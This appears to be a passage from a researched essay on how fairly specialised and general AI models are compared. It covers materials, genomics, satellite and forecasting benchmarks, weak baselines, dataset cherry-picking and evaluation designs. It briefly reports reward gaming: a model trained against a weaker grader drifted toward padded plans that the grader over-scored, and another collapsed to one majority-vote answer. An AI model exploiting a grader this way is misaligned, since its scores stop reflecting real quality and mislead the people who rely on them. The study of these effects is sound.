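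AI labellers also sorted the models' mistakes by cause, and experts reviewed the results. For three of the four specialised models, about 40% of the mistakes came from relying on familiar facts instead of what the picture showed, compared with a median of 21.5% across all the models. Heavy training on scientific text could plausibly raise this share, but the fourth specialised model's share was 24.3%, close to the median, and without scores for the base models it is impossible to say whether the training was the cause.

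InternLM was aiming at abilities that SEE doesn't cover. Its 35-billion-parameter model can generate crystal structures and detect earthquakes in sensor data. *Intern-S2-Preview* argues that tests should also measure whether a model can carry out a scientific workflow with tools. Alibaba's team did run a version of SEE with web search or a code interpreter, but only on 11 general models and none of the specialised ones. All 11 scored higher with tools.

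### Research plans: a builder's own test that the specialised model lost

A test written by a model's developers does not always favour their model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a project led from Meta, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B to write research plans. AI models first extracted a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan from each of thousands of papers. During training, a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-30B graded each plan, and the reward was the share of requirements met, minus a penalty if the plan ran over 750 words.

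For the main comparison, three general models graded the plans. The table gives the average percentage of requirements met, calculated from the three graders' scores.

| Source of the research goals | Qwen3-30B before | After training on that field | Grok-4 | GPT-5-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers | 25.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 46.5 |
| Recent preprints in eight subjects | 27.3 | 30.6 | 30.9 | 49.7 |
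| Medical papers | 39.6 | 45.0 | 41.9 | 59.0 |

Training raised the scores by three to six points, or 12% to 23% relative to the base model. The study's summary gives 12–22%, while its results section gives 10–15%. The trained model roughly matched Grok-4 but scored 14 to 19 points below GPT-5-Thinking. GPT-5-Thinking was one of the graders and graded its own answers highly, but it still leads by 11 to 16 points when its grades are excluded.

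The same group wrote the test, built the training data by the same method and trained the model, and it still reported that the model clearly lost. One reason may be that the researchers were presenting a training method, so they needed to show only that the model beat the one it was built on. A company selling a specialised model has to beat the general models that its customers could use instead. Published losses may therefore be more common in papers about methods than in product announcements.

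To check the method, the researchers also asked machine-learning experts who had no part in the automatic grading to compare plans for 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgments. They found its plans sounder but less feasible.

Training a model on a test can make the test a worse measure of what its builder wants. After about 120 steps, the grades the original model gave the new plans kept rising, but those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger outside model, began to diverge. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues used Claude's grades to stop the training early.

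Training probably did not teach the model about a particular field. The version trained on medical papers did better on the preprints than the version trained on preprints, 32.1% to 30.6%. The researchers suggest that the training drew out an ability to plan that the model already had. If so, a better prompt might have produced some of the gain.

### Bias or a different interest

FrontierMat and SEE each favoured the kind of model its authors make. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a team can write a test that suits its model without meaning to. The FrontierMat team collects papers on composites, so it trained its model on composites and wrote many test questions about them. The clinical assistants also did best on questions from their own users. FrontierMat is probably the more useful of the two tests for a laboratory that develops composites, just as a company's own labels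 are the right test of a labelling model.

One way to tell a biased test from a narrow one is to check whether the gain also appears on tests that other people wrote. FrontierMat-Model scored 8.6 points higher than its base model on MSQA and 14.0 points higher on MatSciBench, two materials tests from other groups. Both models used the same prompts and settings. The materials training therefore taught the model more than how to do well on one test. Its average on six tests of general ability also rose slightly, from 79.0% to 79.8%.

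Its tie with GPT-6 Astra has no such support. The team quotes general models' scores on MSQA and MatSciBench, but they come from older models tested under other settings, and nobody has published GPT-6 Astra's scores on those tests under the same conditions.

Each side could also run its models on the other's test. FrontierMat needs only text, so the Intern models could be tested on it, and Alibaba has released 1,049 of SEE's questions. If the Intern models also scored below the general models on FrontierMat, the pictures in SEE would be a less likely explanation for their poor results on that test.

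## Genomics, satellite images and time series: when weak baselines flatter the foundation model

In genomics, satellite imaging and forecasting, many published comparisons come from people who build large pretrained models, so the usual bias favours the broader model.

The broad models in these fields are foundation models, not chatbots, and each works across one kind of data but is of little use outside it. A foundation model for DNA learns from billions of letters of genetic sequence, often by predicting letters that its developers have hidden. Researchers then fine-tune it for a task such as finding where genes start. Other foundation models learn from satellite images, or from time series such as hourly electricity demand. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a forecasting model can handle new series but, unlike a language model, cannot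 handle new types of problem.

The foundation model is compared with an ordinary model trained only on labelled examples of the target task, which is called supervised training. Here the foundation model counts as the general model and the supervised model as the specialised one. The main study of these comparisons instead uses "specialized" for foundation models that belong to a specialised field.

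### Building a stronger rival

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, found that many papers compared a new foundation model only with other foundation models. Most of the forecasting models they examined were fully compared with just one simple linear method. McGreivy and Hakim found that weak baselines are also common in physics.

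To build better rivals for genomics and satellite images, they started from wide ResNet and UNet, two standard convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the data. They automated the work that an engineer would normally do by hand, using only data from the target task:

1. A search program chooses how many neighbouring points each filter covers and how far apart those points are, separately for each layer.
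2. A second program tries 200 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and drops the weak ones early.
3. The best combination trains for 200 passes through the data. The program keeps the version that does best on validation examples held back from training.

This approach did not do well enough in forecasting, so Xu and colleagues went back to linear autoregression, a method about a century old. It predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the last L values:

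x̂(t+1) = α₀ + α₁x(t) + α₂x(t−1) + … + α_L x(t−L+1)

Auto-ARIMA, the usual automated version, uses only about the last five values by default. For hourly electricity demand, that leaves out the previous day's peak. Xu and colleagues allowed the look-back length L to go up to 512 and chose it with a standard statistical criterion. The largest resulting model has 513 parameters.

### Results in the three fields

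The table gives average results using all the labelled data. The genomics score combines several measures with a maximum of 1, the satellite score is a percentage, and the forecasting figure is an error, so lower is better.

| Field | Tasks | Best foundation model | Best simple model before tuning | Simple model after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | 18 | 0.725 (Caduceus-PH) | 0.694 (wide ResNet) | 0.761 |
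| Satellite images | 9 | 78.8 (DOFA-Large) | 75.7 (UNet) | 77.9 |
| Forecasting (error) | 28 | 0.538 (TTM) | 0.556 (autoregression) | 0.551 |

The tuned network came first in genomics, but its lead depends on the 10 of 18 tasks that involve chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around. It did very well on those. On the other eight, a foundation model called NT-Multispecies beat it every time, though never by more than about 0.03. NT-Multispecies also won two of the histone tasks, for 10 wins out of 18, but it had the lower average because its wins were narrow and some of its losses were large.

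In satellite imaging, every foundation model beat the untuned standard networks, and three still beat the tuned one, by less than a point. In forecasting, four foundation models had lower average errors than the 513-parameter model. These results are better evidence that pretraining added little on these tests than that simple models perform better.

Forecasting shows most clearly how much the baseline matters. MOMENT, a foundation model with 385 million parameters, had an average error of 0.550. That was 39% lower than Auto-ARIMA's 0.896, but only 1% lower than the error of untuned autoregression with a long memory.

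Pretraining helped more when Xu and colleagues repeated some of the tests with 20% of the labelled data. In genomics, NT-Multispecies led the tuned network by 0.656 to 0.595, reversing the earlier result. DOFA-Large's lead on satellite images grew from about 1 point to 2.8. Xu and colleagues describe their simple models as still competitive, which is fair for satellite images and forecasting but overstated for genomics. A laboratory with few labelled examples has a better reason to use a foundation model than the headline results suggest.

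### How much tuning each side got

In genomics, Xu and colleagues took the foundation models' scores from published papers, whose authors had good reason to tune their own models well. The test came from the makers of NT-Multispecies, yet their model lost on average.

In satellite imaging, they fine-tuned the foundation models themselves, testing four learning rates for each. They tried 200 combinations of settings for the supervised network, but it took much less computing to train, so its development and tuning used only about 29 GPU-hours. The three foundation models whose computing use they list took 58 to 82 each. These figures leave out pretraining.

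The foundation models had an advantage too, since Xu and colleagues followed earlier papers in choosing the models' settings without a validation set. Even so, the models scored systematically lower than the original papers had reported on the same tests. Either the published scores were too high or four learning rates were too few to try. If four were too few, the foundation models' true lead on satellite images is larger than the table shows.

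Xu and colleagues also made choices that could favour their own side. They replaced their convolutional forecasting method when it did poorly. They left some foundation models out of the main forecasting comparison, including Toto, partly because it was not public and had results on only six of the seven datasets. On those six, Toto's average error was 0.505, against 0.534 for the tuned autoregression. They report this and note that most of Toto's lead came from a single dataset, which could reflect contamination or real skill on that kind of data.

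### Choosing the datasets

A forecasting team also has many public datasets to choose from. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much that choice could change which method wins. They ranked 13 forecasting methods, seven classical and six neural networks, on every small group drawn from 13 datasets, and counted how many methods ranked first on at least one group.

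| Datasets reported | Methods that could come first | Methods that could make the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 (54%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| 4 | 6 of 13 (46%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| 6 | | 10 of 13 (77%) |

Forecasting papers typically use four datasets, and there are 715 ways to pick four from 13. Informer, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a team could have presented it as the best method by choosing the right five. By one estimate, going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

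These percentages describe what a team could do, and Roque and colleagues did not measure how often teams do it. Their definition of cherry-picking also includes innocently choosing datasets that happen to be unrepresentative. None of the 13 methods was a pretrained foundation model, but people who build those could choose datasets in the same way.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this more crudely, with a deliberately silly way to compare two series that throws away the first quarter of each. The method did badly across the whole archive, but reporting only 20 chosen datasets would show it beating the standard method on every one.

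Xu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using benchmarks that others had already put together. But 16 of their 28 forecasting tasks come from a single collection, ETT, so the average covers fewer kinds of data than a reader might expect from 28 tasks.

### Newer forecasting models

Foundation models for forecasting have improved since 2024. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three of them beat every listed statistical and neural baseline on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 tasks, without training on the target series. The review adds that whether their pretraining data included the test data is a separate question.

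*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) used two recently collected datasets, on road traffic and Polish electricity demand, to reduce the risk of contamination. The best foundation models had errors of about 3.9% when forecasting electricity demand 12 hours ahead, compared with 14% for an ARIMA model. On a third dataset, the prices of a US stock market fund, a random walk did as well as the foundation models one day ahead.

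The electricity result is impressive, but the baselines were weak. The ARIMA model did slightly worse than predicting the recent average, which had an error of 13%, so it probably missed the daily cycle. The only neural baseline, PatchTST, had a single layer because the team wanted it to run about as fast as the foundation models. Michael and colleagues did not include long-memory autoregression, which would have been a harder test.

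The foundation models' uncertainty estimates also varied in accuracy. Each model gave a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time. On the longest traffic forecasts, TimesFM's ranges contained it only about 7% of the time, while those from Chronos-2 and TiRex did so close to 80% of the time. A team that reported only average error would miss this difference.

Two other studies of fine-tuning seem to disagree, but both can be right because they used different baselines. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting models with the same models before fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning consistently made them more accurate. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned foundation models with smaller dedicated models, and found that the foundation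 models did not consistently do better by enough to justify their size.

On current evidence, foundation models are probably the better choice for a new series with little history. It is less clear whether they beat a well-tuned simple model on a series with years of data.

### Newer results in genomics and satellite imaging

In *DNA Language Models*, Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026) compared the DNA foundation model DNABERT-2 with two convolutional networks on 28 datasets, training each model with and without pretraining. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

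| Model | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 | 66.9 | 46.0 |
| ConvNova | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| U-Net | 57.8 | 57.5 |

DNABERT-2 needed pretraining, which barely helped the convolutional networks. DNABERT-2 still came out ahead, but nearly three-quarters of its lead over ConvNova trained from scratch came from five datasets on where certain proteins bind to human DNA. On promoters, the stretches of DNA where a gene's activity starts, U-Net without pretraining outscored pretrained DNABERT-2 by 81.2 to 77.4.

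*Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) suggests why the benefit is modest. Neighbouring letters of DNA give little information about a hidden one, so a model trained to guess hidden letters has less to learn from than a language model does. None of these genomics comparisons included the newer Evo 2, and biologists use such models to explore genomes as well as to make predictions.

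In satellite imaging, it is hard to tell which model is ahead. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, audited 152 papers, which used 401 benchmarks. They found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported the same model on the same benchmark with what looked like the same method. Most of these scores agreed closely, but 47 differed by at least 5 points and 18 by at least 10. For example, two papers reported scores of 30.1 and 62.2 for the model CROMA on mapping cashew plantations. Possible causes include scores copied from papers that used a different setup and baselines rerun with less tuning. Because of these differences, a one-point lead over a score from another paper is weak evidence that a model is better.

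*GeoSANE* (2026) reports a result in favour of pretraining for its own system, which learns from existing satellite models and generates starting parameters for new ones. On ten datasets, networks that started from these parameters beat identical networks that started from random ones. This is a good way to measure what the starting parameters add, but the network trained from random parameters can be a weak baseline. DNABERT-2 without pretraining, for example, scored 15 points below ConvNova, a network that needed no pretraining. A satellite network designed for training from scratch might likewise have beaten the randomly started networks in GeoSANE's comparison.

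### The same task with different rivals

Both genomics studies include the ten histone tasks, so comparing their results can show how much the quality of the baseline matters. The table averages the published scores on the same scale as before, though the two teams may have split the data differently.

| Model | Xu and colleagues | Karpinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2, pretrained | 55.1 | 56.0 |
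| U-Net, no pretraining | 56.5 | 47.1 |
| ConvNova, no pretraining | | 55.0 |
| Wide ResNet, no pretraining | 66.3 | |
| Xu's tuned network, no pretraining | 69.4 | |

DNABERT-2 scored almost the same in both studies, but it was 1 point ahead of the best supervised network in one and 14 points behind in the other. Someone who read only one of the studies would get the wrong idea of how settled the question is.

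Xu's team built the supervised network and put its effort there, just as Bridgewater's team focused on tuning Qwen and Microsoft's on prompting GPT-4. So neither a win for general models nor a win for specialised ones is suspicious in itself. A reader needs to check which model the team built, how hard it worked on the other one, and who chose the tasks. In genomics, a buyer can also test the models directly, because developing, tuning and training the supervised network took Xu's team only about two GPU-hours.

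## What separates a real gap from an artefact of the comparison

Specialised models won some comparisons in medicine, text labelling, programming and science, and general models won others. The comparisons also differed in who wrote the test, which models were tested and how much work went into getting good answers from the general models.

| Case | Who wrote the test | Source of the questions | Specialised side / general side | Effort on the general side | Winner | Did the specialised lead last? |
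|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | Neither side | Professional exams | Tuned PaLM 2 / GPT-4 | Plain prompts, then Medprompt | Specialised, then general | About eight months |
| Clinical assistants | Three research groups, one working with OpenEvidence | GPT's users, OpenEvidence's users, or doctors consulting specialists | Undisclosed bases / GPT, Gemini and Claude | Mostly light | General in one study, specialised in two | Unknown |
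| Relation extraction | Neither side | Public labelled datasets | Tuned Llama 3B / GPT-5.4 | No worked examples, 64 tokens | Specialised | So far, on similar finance tasks |
| Programming olympiad | Contest organisers | New problems | Tuned o1 / o3 | 1,024 answers per problem | Specialised, then general | About five months |
| Materials science | The specialised side (FrontierMat), the general side (SEE) | Research experiments | Tuned Qwen3.5-35B / GPT-6 Astra (on FrontierMat) | Full reasoning, no worked examples | Tie on FrontierMat, general on SEE | Too recent to tell |
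| DNA, satellite images, time series | Mostly neither side | Public scientific datasets | Small models trained on the task / pretrained foundation models | Light tuning or published scores | Mixed and narrow | Disputed |

Newer general models took the lead on exam questions and contest problems, which are public, plentiful and easy to check. Adapted models did better when they had to follow one group of annotators' rules or learn from private records such as NYU's. Models trained for one task also did fairly well on DNA, satellite images and time series, but their leads were narrow, and they were compared with foundation models for the same kind of data, not chatbots.

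Six cases cannot prove that this pattern is general. Surprising results get more attention and are documented better, so well-documented cases are not a fair sample. The cases also differ in several ways at once. In relation extraction, for example, the labels were fixed, but the general models also had no worked examples and almost no room to reason, and any of these could explain why they lost.

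A rule that fits six outcomes is also easy to find once the outcomes are known. If the outcomes were coin tosses, a rule fixed in advance would match all six one time in 64. Someone who tried 20 unrelated rules after seeing the outcomes would have about a 27% chance of finding one that matched.

Stronger evidence comes from designs that each remove one cause of a misleading gap.

| Design | What it removes | Main cost | Result that would favour specialising |
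|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two | An old or weak base on one side | Adapting the newest base as well | Adaptation helps the new base about as much as the old one |
| Train-before-test | Unequal preparation | Training data for every test and access to every model's parameters | The specialised model stays ahead after all models get the same training |
| Test-time alignment | Unequal familiarity with the task | Several times the computing of a normal test | The lead survives the alignment |
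| Random tasks, with questions from both sides' users | Choice of task | Building tests for tasks that nobody picked for convenience | The average gap over the sampled tasks is positive |
| Fresh or private questions | Contamination | New questions for each round | The lead is as large on unseen questions |
| Equal elicitation budgets | Unequal effort | Working as hard on the rival as on one's own model | The lead holds at any budget a buyer would pay for |
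| Preregistration | Choice of what to report | Losing the freedom to drop a bad result | Specialised models win most of the registered comparisons |
| A run by neither builder | Part of every bias above | Getting access to both products | The outside result matches the builder's |
| Re-running old comparisons | Out-of-date rivals | Little, if the test still exists | The lead outlasts several generations of general models |

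### The two-by-two design

A two-by-two design needs four scores: an old base (B_old), its adapted version (S_old), a new base (B_new) and the new base after adaptation (S_new). Most studies that report a general model catching up compare S_old with B_new, so the general model wins if base models have improved by more than adaptation improved the old base. This comparison doesn't measure S_new, the score that matters to anyone deciding whether to adapt a model today.

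*Medmarks* contains a real example of the missing score. It rates each model by a weighted average win rate, on which higher is better. These are the figures for its tests with checkable answers:

| Base | Untuned | Tuned for medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 (Baichuan-M2) |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.559 | Missing |

The newer untuned model's slight lead over the older tuned one doesn't show that medical tuning is pointless, because the three known scores don't include one for a tuned Qwen3. If the same tuning added another 0.052 to Qwen3, its score would rise from 0.559 to 0.611, and the tuned model would be clearly ahead. If tuning added nothing, the score would stay at 0.559.

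In a larger pair of models, Baichuan-M3, a medical version of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, scored 0.598 on the checkable tests and its base scored 0.603, so the adaptation added nothing there. On open-ended tests scored by AI judges, Baichuan-M3 led its base by 0.568 to 0.516. Some of Baichuan-M2's earlier gain may also have come from reasoning rather than medical adaptation, because Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and its base is not.

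All four scores exist for Qiskit, an open-source toolkit for programming quantum computers. In the Qiskit-HumanEval test, a model writes short programs, each counted as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks. *Qiskit Code Assistant* (2024) continued the pretraining of the Granite-20B model on Qiskit code, including 80 million tokens that the model had never seen. *Quantum Verifiable Rewards for Post-Training Qiskit Code Assistant* (Dupuis, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) adapted a newer base model through a longer training process, which included training on programs checked on quantum computers or simulators. The Granite scores below are as reprinted in *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (Novo, Bastidas-Jossa and colleagues, 2026).

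| Base | Untuned | Tuned for Qiskit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-20B | 20.8% | 46.5% | +25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 39.7% | 50.3% | +10.6 |

The base model's score rose by 19 points, and the gain from Qiskit training fell by more than half. The two tuned scores alone would make the training look slightly more effective than before.

The two rows are not fully comparable because the test seems to have grown in between. The Granite percentages correspond to 21 and 47 correct programs out of 101, while the later test has 151 tasks. The gain within each row is therefore more reliable than the comparison between rows.

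Medical studies also suggest that adaptation often adds less to a stronger base. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found that MedGemma did better than Gemma 3 in most specialties with 4 billion parameters, but had no advantage in kidney medicine, neurology or radiology with 27 billion. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) found that medical adaptation clearly improved models with 7 billion parameters but made one with 24 billion worse. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), adaptation improved two small models by about 17% and 20% relative to their bases, but the untuned Qwen3-8B had the highest average.

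This evidence has limits. In *Medmarks*, the gain from medical tuning shrank only a little with size, from 0.057 for the small Gemma model to 0.041 for the larger one. The method that hurt the 24-billion-parameter model merged two sets of parameters, which may have been partly to blame, according to the study. A fair two-by-two test therefore takes more than one extra training run, because the team also has to find a recipe that suits the new base model.

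### Train-before-test

The two-by-two design still leaves GPT or Claude without any adaptation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed that difference for open models by preparing every model in the same way:

1. They chose 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning.
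2. They fine-tuned 61 models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, on each benchmark's training examples. Each model made five passes through the data, at three different learning rates.
3. For each model and benchmark, they kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. This gave 1,464 tuned models.
4. They ranked the models on each benchmark's test questions and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau.

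With the extra training, the average tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, two benchmarks rank a share (1 + tau)/2 of model pairs in the same order, so that share rose from about 76% to 88% on average. For the two medical benchmarks, tau rose from 0.62 to 0.80.

Much of what looks like a special ability at one task seems to come from earlier training on similar tasks. A model that looks unusually good at medical questions may have had more of them in its training data, and the difference shrinks when every model gets the same extra training. After this training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. Among Qwen models alone, it accounted for 93%.

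The study is only indirect evidence about specialised models, because all 61 models came from general families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Including them might have lowered agreement.

Jeong and colleagues ran the more direct test by giving the same further tuning to medical models and to the general models they were built from. On medical knowledge questions, the medical models won 53.8% of comparisons, tied the rest and lost none. On questions about clinical notes, they won 6.7%, tied 90.7% and lost 2.7%. Medical pretraining had a real but small benefit for exam-style knowledge and almost none for reading patient records. Medical models built from the newer Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built from Llama 2.

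This design needs training data for every benchmark, and many benchmarks no longer include any. It also needs models that outsiders can fine-tune. Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult, so we can't yet use the design to settle most comparisons between a specialised model and the leading general ones.

### Test-time alignment

The result of train-before-test also depends on the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative uses the test questions themselves and only one answer:

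1. They pick one question with a known answer. The model answers it many times, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct attempts. This mainly teaches the model what kind of answer the test expects.
2. They take the test questions without their answers. The model writes 32 answers to each, and the most common one is treated as correct. Reinforcement learning rewards every attempt that matches it.
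3. They test the model in the usual way.

In the second step, the reward for answer aᵢ is

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ is the most common of a₁, …, a₃₂, and 0 otherwise

This works only if the model usually gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first step on a test of hospital diagnoses, one small model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and scored 25.0%.

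Wang and Heckel applied the method to base models and to versions that others had tuned for mathematical reasoning. The tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a reported average lead of 27 points over the base, and nearly all of it disappeared. The results for a small Llama model on 500 mathematics problems were similar:

| Llama-3.2-3B | Published score | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6% | 40.5% |
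| Tuned version (Oat-Zero) | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 |

A score of 0.6% is three problems out of 500, so the base model was probably failing to answer in the required way. The published scores also come from papers that may have used different prompts and settings, which could explain why the tuned model did worse after alignment than before.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. Their results support this but can also be read differently. The alignment is itself hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning on the benchmark's questions, so the aligned base model is no longer untuned. The experiment shows that the base model could reach nearly the same level with only one labelled answer, but anyone who used the base model as downloaded would still have got almost nothing right.

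Wang and Heckel aligned models on half of the mathematics problems and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, so memorising individual questions does not explain the result.

Some gains remain after alignment. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the worked answers of a much stronger model, still consistently outperformed the base model. A result like this would count as a real advantage of adaptation.

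Alignment also raised a small MedGemma model from 69.4% to 86% on the hospital diagnosis test, so an unfamiliar format can hide a specialised medical model's ability too.

In one trial, the whole procedure took about two hours, 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while train-before-test took about 32 times as long. But majority voting needs answers that software can compare, so it doesn't suit computer programs, where two correct answers can look quite different, and it would not suit legal memos either. It also needs access to the model's parameters, as train-before-test does.

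### Is equal tuning what buyers want to know about?

A buyer choosing between two finished products can reasonably object that equal tuning is irrelevant. If a bank can buy a tuned model today and has no plans to tune GPT, the useful comparison is between the products as sold. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend keeping ordinary tests for judging whether a model is ready to use.

Tuning every model equally can also remove the advantage the buyer is paying for. For instance, the gap might disappear if an evaluator gave Bridgewater's private examples to every rival, but rival developers won't get those examples in practice.

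The objection is weaker for a buyer who has not yet decided whether to adapt a model. That buyer needs to know which base model will be best after adaptation and how much adaptation improves a current one. A ranking of untuned models can be a poor guide to the first, and the second requires comparing S_new with B_new. Equal tuning also matters when a product's win is used as evidence that specialised training gives a model abilities that general training can't.

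### Random tasks, and questions from both sides' users

Preparing both models equally does not remove bias from the choice of task. Evaluators can correct this by defining a population, such as all the questions a hospital's doctors ask an AI system in a month, and drawing the test at random from it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by 29 experts. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling and 7.0% used it exclusively, while 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it won't predict how the model handles larger numbers.

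The clinical studies show why the population matters. A fair sample would take questions from the records of both the general chatbot and the clinical assistant, put each question to both systems, and report the gap for each source. If a share w of all questions goes to the general chatbot, then

overall gap = w × (gap on the chatbot's questions) + (1 − w) × (gap on the assistant's questions)

Suppose the assistant trails by 10 points on questions from the chatbot's users and leads by 15 on questions from its own users. If 70% of all questions go to the chatbot, the assistant is 2.5 points behind overall. If 30% do, it is 7.5 points ahead. Both results are unbiased because they describe different populations. A hospital can work out from its records what share of its questions go to the chatbot.

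Sampling questions is enough to compare two products on one task, but to find out whether specialised models generally win, researchers would have to sample tasks. In the earlier worked example with invented numbers, specialised models trailed by 3 points on average but led by 4.4 in the comparisons that people reported. A random sample of only 30 tasks would estimate the average to within about 2.4 points 95% of the time. Collecting more of the reported comparisons would only estimate the 4.4-point lead more precisely.

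Many randomly chosen tasks would have no specialised model. Researchers would have to make one for each of them with a fixed method and budget, which would be expensive, and the result would apply only to models specialised with that method and budget.

An easier check is to compare models' scores on tests that different people wrote. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that scores on two independently built benchmarks should correlate strongly if both measure the same skill. If models that do well on FrontierMat did badly on SEE, at least one would be a poor measure of general scientific reasoning.

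### Fresh questions, equal budgets and outside testers

New olympiad problems and NYU's private queries both avoided contamination because no developer had seen them. Publishing such questions lets others check the result but also lets developers train on them, so each new round of testing needs a new set.

Equal elicitation budgets are hard to define. Evaluators could give each side the same number of prompts to try, the same amount of money or the same number of attempts per question, and these choices can favour different models.

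In the Qiskit study by Novo and colleagues, the general model's lead grew when it was given more attempts and tools. With one attempt and a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 68.9% of the tasks, against 46.5% for the tuned Granite model. When the general models could also search Qiskit's documentation and code and make up to five repairs, Claude reached 85.4%. But the error messages for these repairs came from the same automatic checks that decided the score. A programmer would not usually have those checks, and the tuned model had only one attempt. The 22-point gap is therefore a fairer comparison than the 39-point one.

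When evaluators can't tune a closed model, they can put worked examples in its prompt. *OraclePhys* (2026) did this for a structural engineering task, predicting how damaged or braced buildings behave. An 8-billion-parameter model tuned on about 4,000 computer-solved structures was still 0.30 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 after Claude received 32 solved examples. Claude did about as well as a formula that takes 30 lines of code.

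This is a good sign of a real advantage, because the gap remained after an attempt to close it. But 32 examples are far fewer than 4,000, and the study does not show how Claude would do with tools for the structural calculations.

Preregistration means publishing the tasks, models, budgets and scoring rules before anyone runs the test. Gringras and Salahshoor registered the plan for their audit of published AI tests and reported that the data did not support one of their registered hypotheses. Preregistering a comparison of models would make it harder to leave out benchmarks with unfavourable results.

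Registration doesn't help if a company tests its model privately first and registers only the tasks it expects to win. An outside group should therefore choose the tasks, or the company should register them before it trains the model.

The outside group must also be neutral, which is hard to arrange. University researchers can have a stake too, as the dispute over the NYU study showed. Outside testers need access to both products on the same terms, but some clinical assistants offer no public API.

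### Catch-up time

Catch-up time is the time between a specialised model's reported lead and the first general model that matches it on the same test. It measures how quickly a specialised model goes out of date. Measuring it takes little time if the test still exists. Novo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 once through all 151 Qiskit tasks in less than ten minutes.

The table combines their scores for general models with those of three specialised models. For the specialised models, the date is the paper's.

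| Date | Model | Kind | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | General | 44.4% |
| May 2024 | Tuned Granite-20B | Specialised | 46.5% |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | General | 47.0% |
| April 2025 | o3 | General | 53.6% |
| July 2025 | Tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Specialised | 56.3% |
| August 2025 | Tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Specialised | 50.3% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | General | 60.3% |
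| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 68.9% |

GPT-4.1 matched the tuned Granite model after about 11 months, but the Granite model may never have had a meaningful lead over the best general model. GPT-4o came out in the same month as the Granite model's paper and scored only 2 points lower than the Granite model, a difference of about three tasks. The published comparisons were with open coding models, the best of which scored 39.6%.

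*QSpark* (Kheiri, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) reported the 56.3% in July 2025, and GPT-5 passed it about a month later. The model from Dupuis and colleagues was behind o3 when its paper came out, but it scored only 1.3 points below the best open model they tested, which was more than 30 times its size.

Novo and colleagues compared the general models only with the tuned Granite model, which they described as the only published Qiskit model tested in a comparable way. Both 2025 Qiskit models had appeared by then. Against Kheiri and colleagues' model, Claude's lead falls from 22 points to 13, and GPT-4.1 and o3 score below it. A re-run can therefore use a weak rival too, in this case one that favours the general models.

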